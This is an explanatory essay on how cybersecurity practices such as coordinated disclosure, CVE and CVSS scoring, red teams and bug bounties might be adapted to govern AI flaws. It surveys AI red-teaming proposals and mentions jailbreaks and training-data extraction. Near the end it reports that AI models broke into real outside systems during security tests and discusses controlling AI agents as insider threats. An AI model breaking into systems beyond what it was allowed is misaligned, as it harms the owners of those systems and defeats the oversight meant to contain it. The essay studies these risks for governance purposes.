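# Cybersecurity institutions and methods as a model for governing AI risk

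## How cybersecurity finds, reports and fixes flaws

Cybersecurity protects computers, networks and data from people who want to steal from them, spy on them or break them. Software always contains mistakes, and attackers can exploit some of them. Since the late 1980s, companies, researchers and governments have therefore built a shared system for finding these mistakes, telling whoever can fix them and warning everyone else. Much of this system rests on custom rather than law. Artificial intelligence (AI) companies and governments now borrow from it. Developers hire teams to attack their models, pay outsiders who report failures and let government testers examine new systems. People disagree about how much AI companies and governments should borrow, partly because an AI system can do harm even when nobody has broken into anything.

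### Vulnerabilities, exploits and patches

A vulnerability is a weakness in a system that someone can use to make it do what its owner forbids. An exploit is a program or sequence of inputs that takes advantage of the vulnerability, and a patch is a change to software that removes it. For example, a web form might pass whatever a visitor types straight to a database. A visitor who types a database command instead of a name may then get back other people's records. A few lines of code that treat every entry as plain text will prevent this. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) traces most ordinary vulnerabilities to isolated mistakes like this one, but also points to a few, such as the processor flaw Spectre, that nobody can fully patch.

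Organisations look for their own vulnerabilities through penetration tests and red teams. For a penetration test, they hire specialists to list as many flaws as they can find within a set scope, such as two weeks on one web application or forty servers. A red team is a group authorised to act as an adversary and look for ways a system fails. In security work it usually imitates a particular adversary, such as a criminal gang that wants the payroll data. It takes whatever route the gang would take, which may include a phone call to the help desk, and it may use one flaw and ignore twenty others. The client learns whether its own staff would notice such an attacker in time. Sinha and colleagues treat this imitation of adversaries as the defining feature of red teaming. The client and red team first agree on rules of engagement, which set what the team may test, how, and what it must report,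 and without which much of the work would be a crime.

### From a private report to a public patch

Outsiders find many flaws too, and they need a way to report them that does not help attackers. Under coordinated disclosure, a researcher reports a flaw privately to those who can fix it and publishes after an agreed time. The researcher sends the report to an address that the software's maker advertises for such reports. So that an engineer can reproduce the problem, the report gives the affected version, the steps to follow and often a harmless demonstration, called a proof of concept. The maker's staff confirm the flaw, judge how serious it is and work out which other products share it. If several companies ship the same faulty code, or if the maker does not answer, the researcher can turn to a coordinator such as the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, which contacts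 everyone affected and tries to keep them to one timetable.

Meanwhile the researcher and the maker keep the details secret for an agreed period. The CERT Coordination Center's default is 45 days, while Google's Project Zero, a team that hunts for flaws in widely used software, gives makers 90. The researcher may publish after the deadline even if no patch exists, which gives the maker a reason to hurry. On the agreed day the maker releases the patch with an advisory and a public identifier for the flaw. Users then need to install the patch before attackers exploit the flaw, because attackers read advisories and can compare the old code with the new to see what the patch repaired.

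The identifier comes from Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), the public system that gives each known software vulnerability a name made up of a year and a serial number, such as CVE-2021-44228. MITRE, a US non-profit, runs the programme with federal money, and hundreds of companies and software projects can assign numbers to flaws in their own products. A software maker in Oslo and a hospital in Ohio can use the number to be sure they mean the same flaw. The number does not indicate how serious the flaw is.

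The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates a vulnerability's severity from 0 to 10. In version 3.1, the current one in 2021, an analyst answers eight questions. Four concern how easily an attacker can use the flaw: whether the attack works over a network, whether it needs special conditions, whether the attacker needs an account, and whether a user must do something first, such as open a file. Three concern the damage to the secrecy, integrity and availability of data. The last is whether the damage spreads beyond the faulty component. Each answer has a fixed weight. The worst answers on ease of attack give 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85, or about 3.9. The worst answers on damage give 6.42 × (1 − 0.44³), or about 5.9. The total, rounded up, is 9.8. If the damage also spreads, a slightly different formula gives the maximum score of 10.

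The risk from a flaw depends on more than its severity score. Security teams can't put off fixing a flaw that scores 6 if criminals are using it this week, but they can probably wait to fix one that scores 9.8 on a machine with no internet connection. They therefore need to know which flaws attackers are exploiting, which of their own machines are exposed and how much harm a failure would do, as Abdullahi argued in *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (2026). The count of new entries passed that number by mid-November, compared with about 40,000 in all of 2024.

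The people who run the system are struggling with that flood. In April 2025, MITRE's contract to run the CVE programme came within a day of lapsing. *Planned NDAA amendment would codify CISA's role in cyber vulnerability program* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes a plan to write federal responsibility for the programme into law. The US government published its own proposals for better CVE records in September 2026. *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program* (Starks, 2026) reports that experts doubted the proposals because they left open how records should identify the affected software, and because the government had not released the measurements needed to judge progress. *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) reports that experts were also sceptical of Gold Eagle, a new federal programme for coordinating vulnerabilities. They said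 the government had promised too much, though they thought the programme might help organisations decide what to patch first. Any proposal to send AI failures through the same channels has to account for the load those channels already carry.

Coordinated disclosure also requires the finder to do skilled work for nothing and trust that the maker will not sue. Bug bounties pay finders for reporting flaws. Netscape offered cash for flaws in its web browser in 1995, and companies such as HackerOne and Bugcrowd now run bounty programmes for other organisations. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of reporting systems and a design for a new one, lists Anthropic's HackerOne form and OpenAI's Bugcrowd form among the places that take reports about AI. Safe harbour is a promise not to sue or ban researchers who test a system in good faith. Researchers want it because anti-hacking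 laws, especially the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, are broad enough to catch people who meant to help. The US Department of Justice announced in 2022 that it would not prosecute people for good-faith security research, but that policy does not stop a company from suing researchers or closing their accounts.

### Where the practices came from

In the early 1970s the US military had "tiger teams" try to get past the protections on its own shared computers, and they generally succeeded. Paul Karger and Roger Schell of the US Air Force described in 1974 how they had broken into Multics, one of the most carefully protected systems of its day. The practice of playing a specific enemy came from war games, and by 1997 the military had combined it with break-in tests. In an exercise named Eligible Receiver that year, a National Security Agency team played a hostile state's hackers and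 attacked the Defense Department's networks with tools that anyone could have downloaded.

The first institution for reporting flaws was created after an accident. On 2 November 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a program that copied itself far faster than he intended and disabled perhaps a tenth of the computers then on the internet. The people trying to stop it had no common point of contact. Within weeks the Pentagon's research agency funded one, the CERT Coordination Center, at Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, where it remains. Staff of the institute also helped write the papers on AI by Sinha and colleagues and by Longpre and colleagues.

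The center at first reported flaws privately to software makers and kept quiet until they had a fix. Because it set no deadline, some makers took as long as they liked. Critics responded with "full disclosure", publishing detailed descriptions of flaws on the Bugtraq mailing list from 1993 in the belief that embarrassment would push makers to fix them. Makers objected that this helped attackers, and in 2001 a Microsoft security manager, Scott Culp, called it "information anarchy". Coordinated disclosure grew out of this dispute as a compromise. The center had already moved towards it in 2000, when it began to publish flaws after 45 days, with or without a patch.

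In the 1990s each security company had its own name for each flaw, so a customer with two scanning tools could not tell whether the tools had found two different flaws or the same one. In 1999 MITRE published the first CVE list, which gave common names to 321 flaws.

### Log4Shell, from report to patch and after

Log4j is free software that records what a program does. Volunteers maintain it under the Apache Software Foundation, a non-profit, and developers have built it into thousands of other programs, though nobody has a full list. In July 2013 the volunteers accepted a contributor's feature that let Log4j fetch data from elsewhere as it wrote its records. None of them saw that an attacker who got the right text into a record could make the machine run the attacker's own code. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US panel of officials and company experts, concluded in its first inquiry, *Review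 of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022), that a reviewer with enough security experience could have caught the flaw at the time. The volunteers had no such reviewer, and the flaw, later nicknamed Log4Shell, stayed in the code for eight years.

On 24 November 2021 a security engineer at Alibaba Cloud, in China, emailed the foundation a description of the problem, the location of the faulty code and a proof of concept. The foundation thought an embargo was impractical because the software was so widely used. Its volunteers worked in public as usual, and anyone could read the proposed changes from 29 November. They added the fix to the code on 5 December and released a trial version the next day, but did not yet issue an advisory. On 9 December the engineer warned the foundation that people were discussing the flaw on WeChat, where a Chinese security company had posted a partly obscured picture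 of an exploit. The Board suspected that someone had worked it out from the trial version, but could not confirm this.

The foundation then brought its release forward. On 10 December, sixteen days after the first email, it published version 2.15.0 and the identifier CVE-2021-44228, which it had the authority to assign. Government analysts gave the flaw a CVSS score of 10.0 because the attack was easy and required no account or action by a user.

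By one company's count, scanning for vulnerable machines jumped within two hours of publication. Five days later, the network company Cloudflare was seeing 400 attempts a second. Defenders had trouble telling attackers from researchers who were scanning the same machines out of curiosity or goodwill. The attention also led people to find more flaws in Log4j, and the foundation had to issue three more versions before the end of December.

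The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which defends civilian systems, handled much of the coordination in the United States. It urged everyone to upgrade on 10 December, opened a public catalogue of affected products on 13 December, and on 17 December ordered civilian federal agencies to deal with the flaw within two weeks. It also ran chat channels where companies and officials shared what they were seeing. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) sent out a response kit, with advice for company boards, and took questions in a live session. One US cabinet department reported 33,000 hours of work on its own networks.

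The Board found less exploitation than many experts had predicted, although it added that nobody collects authoritative figures. It judged that most people had done their jobs well. A correct patch was available after sixteen days, but in July 2022 many organisations had still not finished patching, and the Board expected vulnerable copies to remain in use for "perhaps a decade or longer".

Alibaba told China's industry ministry about the flaw on 13 December, 19 days after it had told Apache. CBS News cited a Reuters report that the Chinese government punished the company for the delay. The Board got no answer from the Chinese government about this. It worried that laws requiring companies to report flaws to the state could let a government exploit the flaws early and deter researchers from going to the maker first, a freedom that coordinated disclosure depends on.

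### The agencies

CISA can give orders to civilian federal agencies but mostly has to persuade everyone else. The National Security Agency (NSA) gathers signals intelligence and protects classified systems, so it has reasons both to get vulnerabilities fixed and to keep some for its own use. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, writes technical standards and keeps the National Vulnerability Database, whose analysts scored Log4Shell. In August 2026 NIST asked for ideas on modernising the database, and *The National Vulnerability Database in an Age of AI* (Leiserson, Lord and Zabierek) proposed four structural changes to the wider CVE system. In Britain the NCSC, part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, is the national technical authority for cybersecurity and advises government, companies and the public.

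Two newer bodies test AI models. The American one is part of NIST and has had three names. The Biden administration set it up as the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025). In September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in their writing. Giella (2026) found in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that they were following the order unevenly. By late October, when FedScoop published *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), the centre had become CAISSI.

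The center's new name appears on NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, which repeats the 2025 list of tasks almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI". CAISSI makes voluntary agreements with developers and tests their models for dangers to national security, such as help with cyberattacks or chemical weapons. It has $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, and in early November 2026 it had no permanent director and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Under Executive Order 14409, the US government also identifies "covered frontier models", which it judges to pass a threshold of cyber capability.

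The British counterpart, UK AISI, began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and became the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025. In *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the UK government said the institute would focus on weapons, cyberattacks and crime, would not work on bias or freedom of speech, and would draw on the NCSC's expertise. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, insisted that its work would not change. Still, within four months two governments had removed "safety" from their institutes' names.

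### Three views of what this offers AI

Sinha and colleagues hold that AI systems are software systems, and that existing security teams and institutions should take responsibility for them, adding expertise where needed. Others, including Longpre and colleagues, would build versions of cybersecurity's methods for AI flaws. An AI flaw here means any reproducible failure of an AI system that can cause harm, whether or not an attacker is involved. Still others think the comparison with cybersecurity is misleading, because the harms they fear most come from what people do with a working system or from what the system does by itself, and patches can't remove those harms.

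## The view that AI is software and existing security institutions should cover it

In November 2024, two CISA officials, Spring and Bawa, argued in *AI Red Teaming* that people who test AI models should stop treating the job as new. They described red teaming as one part of AI testing, which is itself part of the testing, evaluation, validation and verification (TEVV) that engineers have applied to software for more than forty years. Verification checks that a program meets its specification, and validation checks that it suits the work its users want it for. Spring and Bawa granted that AI needs some new tools and benchmarks, but saw no reason for companies to pay for a second testing process that largely duplicates the first.

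### Ordinary software is dangerous and erratic too

Spring and Bawa cited the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine whose faulty software led to several deaths in the 1980s, in response to the common claim that AI needs its own tests because it can endanger lives. The machine's flaw was a race condition, in which operations run in the wrong order. Such errors occur unpredictably, and engineers may struggle to say which line of code to change. People say much the same about AI models. Like AI, the software that helps a car brake on a slick road when a pedestrian steps out has to cope with situations its designers never saw. Ordinary programs can also be erratic, just as an AI model may pass a test once and fail it the next time. In 2021, a change to a few bytes of input could give an attacker control of a machine running the popular web server NGINX.

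The examples about safety and unfamiliar conditions are good. The argument about erratic behaviour is weaker. It uses Rice's theorem, a result in the theory of computation, to show that nobody can in general prove non-trivial properties of a program ahead of time. But the theorem only rules out a single procedure that works for every program. Engineers can still prove a lot about a particular program, and *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2018) names a compiler and an operating-system kernel for which they had done so. The experts at the workshop behind that report largely doubted that anyone could do the same for complex AI systems. So testers of AI have to rely more on trial runs than testers of the most carefully built software do.

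CISA chose a narrower scope when it had to run a reporting channel. Seven weeks after the post, it explained how companies could report AI security incidents and vulnerabilities through its existing partnership with industry. CISA's *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook Fact Sheet* (2025) excludes AI safety (risks to "human life, health, property, or the environment"), fairness and ethics. Spring and Bawa had quoted a NIST definition of safety in almost the same words when they argued that software testers already deal with safety.

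Part of the reason is probably legal. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protected companies that shared signs of an attack or defences against one, and it covered information about AI only if it fell into one of those categories. A company that reported a chatbot for giving dangerous medical advice probably would not have been protected. CISA did not contradict itself, because the post was about testing and the playbook was about reporting. But if existing institutions are to cover AI, legislators may have to change what those institutions are allowed to do.

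### Borrowing the word

AI researchers have discussed learning from computer security since at least 2018. That year Brundage and colleagues, a group of 26 from universities, companies and non-profits, urged the field to adopt best practices from computer security, including red teams and confidential reports of flaws. They left open whether existing disclosure practices would work for AI, and asked what the equivalent of a patch would be. In *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, a larger group, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020), recommended that AI developers run red-team exercises and try paying outsiders who found bias or safety problems. They thought existing red-teaming methods were insufficient for AI, and noted that few developers knew much about threat modelling, which means working out who might attack a system, what they want, what resources they have and how they operate.

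Developers adopted the term "red teaming", though not always the practice it describes in security. In August 2023 the White House co-hosted a public contest at DEF CON, a hacker conference, where thousands of people signed up to try to make eight language models misbehave. For example, contestants tried to get a model to insist on a wrong answer to a maths problem or reveal a fake credit card number. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, objected that this was closer to stress testing than to red teaming in the security sense, because contestants didn't have to break into a system. It wanted testers to examine model theft and tampering with training data as well. It also warned regulators against calling all AI testing "red-teaming", much as Spring and Bawa would a year later.

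### Attackers take the easiest way in

Sinha and colleagues made the fullest case for the view in September 2025. They argue that a chatbot, a self-driving car or an AI agent consists of one or more models wrapped in many layers of ordinary software, and an attacker has no reason to care which layer fails. For example, if a shop's support chatbot can look up orders, someone who wants the customers' addresses might persuade the model to reveal them, or might exploit an old flaw in the web server instead. A red team that tests only the model or only the server will miss flaws in the other. Parts that are secure on their own can also become insecure in combination, while the right controls can let engineers build a secure system around an insecure part.

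Two CISA officials, Lai and Spring, had used the same reasoning in August 2023 in *Software Must Be Secure by Design, and Artificial Intelligence Is No Exception*. Adversarial inputs, which someone has altered to fool a model, can make a car misbehave or hide an object from a security camera. Lai and Spring accepted that such attacks differ in practice from ordinary ones. But an attacker who wants to change a model's output can also use well-established methods to take over the computer it runs on. They therefore thought that problems specific to AI matter mainly once the rest of the system is secure, and told AI engineers to start with existing security practices, including CVE identifiers.

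Sinha and colleagues name four things that security teams have and AI red teams lack: threat models, rules of engagement, habits of disclosure and mature tools. On threat models, they repeat a criticism of research on jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to produce what its developer forbids. Researchers compete to raise the success rate of these prompts, often without asking whether the attacker could have found the same material with a web search. On disclosure, they describe a team that found a way to extract training data from language models. The team told OpenAI, which patched the flaw, but Google later released models with the same flaw, which better coordination might have prevented.

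They complain that security testers can download Kali Linux or Metasploit, free collections of many well-maintained programs, while AI testers mostly get research code that nobody maintains. CSET's *AI Red Teaming Design Threat Models and Tools* did catalogue 18 tools that could run tests on a model directly and 5 that helped testers in other ways. That count doesn't measure quality, though, and *AVISE* (2026), which presents a framework for testing the security of AI systems, still found the field lacking in April 2026, with most tools designed for older kinds of machine learning. It cites a finding that most frameworks for language models treat each test run as an isolated event, even though testing a model whose answers vary requires combining the results of many runs.

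They also write that, where possible, expanding the security system to cover AI will be "easier, faster, and cheaper" than starting again, but they give no figures. The claim is plausible for things like contracts, reporting templates and training courses, which cost little to adapt. It is less plausible for the CVE programme, which was already struggling to keep up with flaws in ordinary software.

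Supporters of this view also appeal to history. Security teams had to learn about the internet, then cloud computing, then connected devices such as cameras and thermostats, and each time they took on the new technology and brought some order to it. This is decent evidence that they can learn another one. But those technologies mostly gave attackers more places to break into, and the teams' main concerns were still theft, spying and sabotage, so this history is weaker evidence that they can handle harms that happen without a break-in.

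The US government has followed the view only in part. President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for CISA to revise its existing incident and vulnerability playbooks to account for AI, according to R Street Institute's *Cyber and National Security Implications of America’s AI Action Plan*. The plan also called for a new centre where companies could share warnings about threats to AI. Industries such as banking and energy have had such centres for years, but this one would be the first not tied to a particular sector, according to Cybersecurity Dive. A CISA official later said the administration still wanted to "get that relationship right", Cybersecurity Dive reported.

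### What 168 papers can show

Sinha and colleagues cite an earlier review by several of them as evidence that AI and cyber red teams work separately. The review covered 99 papers on AI red teams and 69 on cyber red teams, and recorded which stages of an engagement each paper mentioned. In a full engagement, the team agrees on terms with the client, scans the client's systems to see what is there, analyses the weaknesses it finds and exploits some of them.

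All 99 AI papers described an attack on an AI component. None mentioned agreeing on terms, scanning, analysing vulnerabilities or exploiting ordinary software. The cyber papers covered the stages better as a group, but none of the 69 described an attack on an AI component.

The way people sort papers may account for some of these zeros. A paper about attacking a language model usually counts as an AI paper, whoever wrote it, so the cybersecurity papers were likely to include few attacks on AI. Many AI papers also come from researchers testing a new attack on a model they can access themselves. These researchers have no client, so they don't negotiate rules of engagement, and neither do security researchers who publish a new attack on a processor.

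A count of papers also leaves out unpublished work, which is probably most red teaming. Company teams may well cover more than the literature does. CSET pointed out in 2023 that Google's account of its red team included attempts to copy a model and to plant hidden triggers in one, and that NVIDIA's covered the whole development process. The review is good evidence that two groups of researchers write about different things, but weaker evidence about what professional teams do. It also can't show whether a merged team would find more problems than two separate teams would. Testing that would require trying both arrangements on the same system and comparing the results, which the paper doesn't do.

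The complaint still appears in Carnegie Mellon SEI's *Operationalizing Wargaming for STPASec of AIE*, a set of slides from March 2026. The slides criticize AI red teaming for attacking the model while neglecting the system, and for having too little connection to real-world harm. They come from the same institute and cite the same review, so they add no independent support.

### What the client and the red team owe each other

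Much of what Sinha and colleagues want AI to take from security is a relationship between the organisation that owns a system (the "host") and the people it allows to attack that system. They set out the duties in pairs.

| The host | The red team |
|---|---|
| Sets the scope, the adversaries to imitate and the results it wants | Advises on these terms from experience, then keeps to them |
| Gives reasonable legal protection to testers who act in good faith | Acts in good faith and stays within the agreed limits |
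| Sets a disclosure policy and allows publication after a grace period | Reports its findings under that policy |
| Settles who will coordinate disclosure, and keeps the team informed | Coordinates disclosure if that is its job, and otherwise considers asking about progress |

The usage policies of leading AI developers often give good-faith researchers no protection, and researchers often publish without following the usual disclosure steps. The list makes both failings easy to see, and a developer could adopt most of it within a month.

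Red teaming assumes that the organization being tested wants to learn about its weaknesses. A bank that hires a red team could lose its own money if it ignores the findings. When an AI product harms its users or strangers, the developer may lose much less, and its contract with the testers gives those people no say. Openly released models pose another problem because a developer can't recall or repair the copies that others have downloaded.

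### When nobody is attacking

The obvious objection is that AI is fundamentally different from other software, so security's methods will impose the wrong structure on a field that is changing fast. For the point about structure, Sinha and colleagues cite Peterson's article *AI Red Teaming* (2025), though they could have chosen a stronger source. Peterson is a product marketing manager at TrojAI, a company that sells AI security products. The article says that AI models can behave unpredictably, absorb biases and respond to subtle manipulation, and that traditional security measures are not equipped for this.

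They reply that even if AI and software are different in kind, "the vulnerabilities to each are not," because attackers follow the path of least resistance through both. This is an effective argument against separating AI security from computer security, since someone who steals a model or uses it to reach a company's files is an intruder, and security teams have experience with intruders. But the argument applies only when there is an attacker, and elsewhere in the paper they describe harms that don't require one.

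Some of these are what they call socio-technical harms, which arise from the way people and society interact with a system. For example, a chatbot might talk to a depressed teenager every night for months and make the depression worse. Nobody has broken in, and the software may be running as intended. They concede that traditional red teams mainly look for harm to organisations, and they advise such teams to consult psychologists or sociologists about socio-technical harms, and chemists or virologists about help with weapons. They also want care for testers who have to read disturbing material. This advice is sensible, but it changes what the security team contributes. The team can still bring rules of engagement, a reporting routine and practice in looking for problems, but the psychologist has to say what counts as a failure and how bad it is.

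Misalignment, where an AI system acts on its own in ways its developers did not intend, is an even harder case for this argument because the software itself is the adversary, as the argument's proponents acknowledge. In 2025 they thought that misaligned systems posed very little risk or misbehaved only in artificial scenarios. That judgement became outdated in 2026, when Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into real outside systems during security tests.

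They suggest that security teams could draw on their experience with insider threats, such as employees who abuse the access their company gave them. Some of that experience carries over easily. A company can limit what an AI agent can reach, record what it does and require a person to approve its riskiest steps, as it might with a new employee. But companies also check an employee's past and rely on the fear of dismissal or prison, and it is hard to see what would replace either for a model.

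## The view that AI needs its own versions of security institutions

Some researchers accept cybersecurity's methods, such as private reports, deadlines and outside audits, but think existing institutions apply them to too few problems. For example, a problem qualifies for a CVE number only if someone can exploit it to damage the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a product. A hiring model that marks down women's applications doesn't qualify, even if anyone can reproduce the result. These researchers want AI institutions that would also cover bias, dangerous advice and other failures that can happen without an attacker.

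### Judging a model by its developer's description

*Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) describes how such a reporting system might work. Cattell is from AI Village, which organises AI contests at DEF CON, and the other two are from Hugging Face, which hosts openly released models. They noticed that the CVE system treated even attacks on machine learning inconsistently. Researchers had found ways past Proofpoint's email filter and Cylance's malware detector, both of which relied on machine-learning models. The Proofpoint problem has a CVE number, but the Cylance problem has none, although the CERT Coordination Center published a note on it.

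Cattell and colleagues prefer the word "flaw" to "vulnerability" partly because machine-learning systems make mistakes even when they work as intended. A spam filter will let some spam through, so a report of one missed email is of almost no use to the developer, but a report of an easy way to get any email past the filter is much more useful. Other mistakes are so serious that a single instance is worth reporting. Cattell and colleagues therefore count as a flaw any unexpected behaviour that falls outside the purpose and limits the developer has stated for the model. This definition covers bias as well as security breaches, but not harm that a model causes while behaving as its developer described.

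Whether a behavior counts as a flaw therefore depends on how the developer has described the system. Many developers already publish model cards, short documents about what a model is for and how well it performs. Under the proposal, a developer would publish a fuller card for the whole system, including any filters around the model. The part on intent would contain a mission statement and, where possible, numbers, such as a false-alarm rate of 0.001 and a miss rate of 0.1 for a malware detector. The part on scope would list problems that the developer can't or won't fix within a year. The card has to cover the whole system because a model may produce hate speech that a filter then catches. If the developer has promised that the filter works, any hate speech that gets through is a flaw.

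Anyone who found a flaw would send the developer sample inputs, the resulting outputs, and an explanation of how these contradict the card. The developer's staff would check that the samples support the claim, then decide whether the behaviour is within scope and violates the intent. They could also reject a report on statistical grounds, for instance because the finder had picked out the few prompts that made a fair model look biased. A finder who disagreed could appeal to an independent panel, which could examine data that the company would not show the finder. If the panel sided with the finder, the developer would have to start work on the flaw. Software would then rerun the samples from time to time, since a flaw fixed in one version can return in the next.

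In security, MITRE handles disputes over CVE numbers, and HackerOne and Bugcrowd have appeals procedures. A panel that settled disputes about AI would face harder questions. For example, a company might promise that its moderation model removes all threats and treats both political parties alike. If one party's supporters post far more threats, the model can't remove every threat and also remove posts from both sides at the same rate. The panel would have to decide which promise to hold the company to.

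The plan's main weakness is that developers write the document by which the panel judges them, so a developer that promises less has fewer flaws to answer for. Cattell and colleagues contrast Llama 2, for which Meta published an extensive card, with a Mistral model whose card is too sparse for this process. As a partial remedy, they propose a "common use" clause. If enough people used a chatbot for medical advice, for example, that use would come into scope even if the developer had not intended it. But Cattell and colleagues do not set the threshold, and the plan does not require developers to take part. They planned a first trial for DEF CON in August 2024.

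### Telling every developer that has the flaw

In 2025, a year before FLARE-AI, Longpre and 33 co-authors proposed a larger system in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*. They came from machine learning, law, security, social science and policy, according to the Knight Institute's *Responsible AI Regulation Supporting Independent Researchers*. Some of them had found a flaw in OpenAI's GPT-3.5, and they thought outsiders were reporting many other flaws badly. Some people who broke AI safeguards, for example, simply posted their methods on social media, according to MIT Media Lab's *Researchers Propose a Better Way to Report Dangerous AI Flaws*.

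They wanted people who find flaws to submit a standard report with the elements that security researchers already include, so that developers could reproduce the flaws and decide which to tackle first. They also wanted developers to run disclosure programmes that cover much more than security and offer safe harbour. Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* describes the protection from account bans, which matters especially for AI. Researchers can often run a private copy of ordinary software, but many leading AI models run only on the developer's computers, so a closed account can end the research. The Knight Institute, which had long sought similar protection for researchers and journalists who study online platforms, supported the idea.

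Finally, they proposed a Disclosure Coordination Center, which would pass each report to every affected developer and keep a public record of known flaws and how developers responded. The CERT Coordination Center does much the same for software. AI developers may need the service even more, because one attack method can work on many models. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (Ee, O'Brien and colleagues, 2023) cites an experiment in which researchers developed attacks on openly released models and then used them against ChatGPT, Bard and Claude. A centre might also have stopped Google from releasing models with a flaw that OpenAI had already patched.

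A central list of unrepaired flaws would also help attackers. Ee and colleagues say that anyone who keeps a database of attacks on AI should carefully consider limiting public access. The centre could withhold details until developers have had time to respond, as coordinated disclosure does for software, but that helps only if developers can repair the flaw in that time.

### Lists of duties and lists of attacks

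Ee and colleagues, at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, asked what developers should do before anyone has a flaw to report. They started from "defence in depth", the principle that nobody should rely on a single layer of protection. In 1961, for example, a US bomber broke up over North Carolina and released two nuclear bombs. The accident disabled three of the four safety mechanisms on one bomb, and only the last prevented a detonation. Nuclear engineers also apply the principle to reactors, but reactors come in few designs and their accidents tend to follow a standard course. Ee and colleagues thought cybersecurity was a better model for AI because its systems change quickly and its adversaries look for gaps.

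One approach borrowed from cybersecurity is a list of functions that every organisation must perform. NIST's Cybersecurity Framework had five in 2023: identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. Its AI framework, published in January 2023, has four: govern, map, measure and manage. A developer using the AI framework might set a risk limit in advance and check against it before each major stage of development. This approach doesn't require predicting who will attack, so it also helps with accidents and unforeseen risks. But it doesn't tell a developer what to do first. It also lacked detail, since security teams could consult a NIST catalogue of more than 1,000 specific measures and AI developers had no equivalent.

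The other approach starts with the attacker and matches a defence to each of the attacker's actions. In the Cyber Kill Chain, a model from the arms company Lockheed Martin, an attack has seven steps, from scouting the target to achieving the final goal, and a defender who blocks any one of them stops the attack. But real attackers skip steps and return to earlier ones. Ee and colleagues therefore prefer MITRE's ATT&CK, a catalogue of more than 300 techniques grouped by purpose, in no fixed order. In a 2020 survey of security staff at 325 companies, 81% of the companies used it, though only 57% of respondents found it helpful for spotting gaps in their security tools. A fixed sequence probably suits AI even less, because someone can attack a chatbot by typing a message into its public page, which leaves few earlier steps to block.

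MITRE also keeps a catalogue for AI, ATLAS, which mostly covers attacks on models. Ee and colleagues would extend it to attacks that people carry out with models, such as large-scale phishing. This would be harder to compile than ATT&CK, which draws mainly on public reports of real break-ins, because it would have to rely more on what researchers think is possible. Ee and colleagues also accept that the approach doesn't help with harms that involve no adversary, such as mass unemployment.

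For these reasons they advise developers to begin with the list of functions. They compared it, along with a list of the stages of AI development, with the promises that leading AI companies made to the White House in July 2023. They found several gaps in the promises, including how companies would monitor models after release and how the results of a risk assessment would affect the decision to release.

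### Four ways to make companies comply

Frameworks like these aren't binding. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues at RAND, 2025) examines how American regulators and industry bodies enforce security rules in other sectors, and outlines four possible approaches for AI. It focuses mainly on stopping outsiders from stealing or tampering with advanced models, a narrower aim than addressing every kind of AI flaw.

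| Model | What it borrows | What a company risks by failing | Security achieved, in RAND's judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government-enforced standards | Risk tiers, security plans and inspections from the rules for chemical plants and nuclear reactors | Fines, suspended operations, public naming | High |
| Federal authorisation | FedRAMP, the scheme that checks cloud companies before federal agencies use them | Loss of federal business | Medium |
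| Industry consortium | Shared standards from the payment-card and electricity industries | Loss of its certificate, public naming | Medium to low |
| Self-regulation with government help | Centres for sharing threat warnings, and government services that test defences and vet staff | No formal penalty | Low |

Under the government approach, the rules would be stricter for AI models trained with more computation. Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations would have to defend them against hostile states and let government teams try to break in. Developers of models below 10²³ would register their models, meet basic standards and certify themselves. Computation is easy to count but only roughly indicates how dangerous a model is. Congress would also have to turn the Commerce Department's small AI testing centre into a regulator with its own inspectors.

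RAND's best evidence is about organisations that assess their own security. When the US health department began to audit health-care organisations instead of relying on their self-assessments, it found that many lacked basic safeguards for patients' records. In 2019 auditors found similar failings among defence contractors that had attested to their own compliance, and the Pentagon later required many contractors to hire outside assessors. These cases count heavily against any model that relies on AI companies to assess themselves.

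There is limited evidence that strict rules prevent break-ins. Mitch and colleagues found too little public data to say which regimes produce the best security. Government rules can also lapse, as those for chemical plants did in 2023. An AI industry consortium would lack the government powers that RAND found even industry-led schemes elsewhere depended on for enforcement. Cybersecurity has also never fully solved its incentive problem. In *Securing the Frontier*, Stifel argues that people prepared poorly for recent AI models partly because of a lack of rewards for building in security from the start, and urges the security community to be honest about which of its methods failed.

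### Planning for a breach

Security teams used to focus on keeping intruders out of a company's network and trusted most of what was inside. Cloud computing, personal devices and remote work made that boundary hard to draw. Many teams now follow "zero trust": they assume an intruder may already be inside and keep checking every user and device.

Wasi and Islam (2025), in *Perspective*, argue that biosecurity should make the same change. Many of its defences compare biological material with lists of known threats, and AI tools might help someone design a pathogen that isn't on any list. Wasi and Islam propose secure records that track biological designs, red teams that test the defences, and organisations that warn one another about threats.

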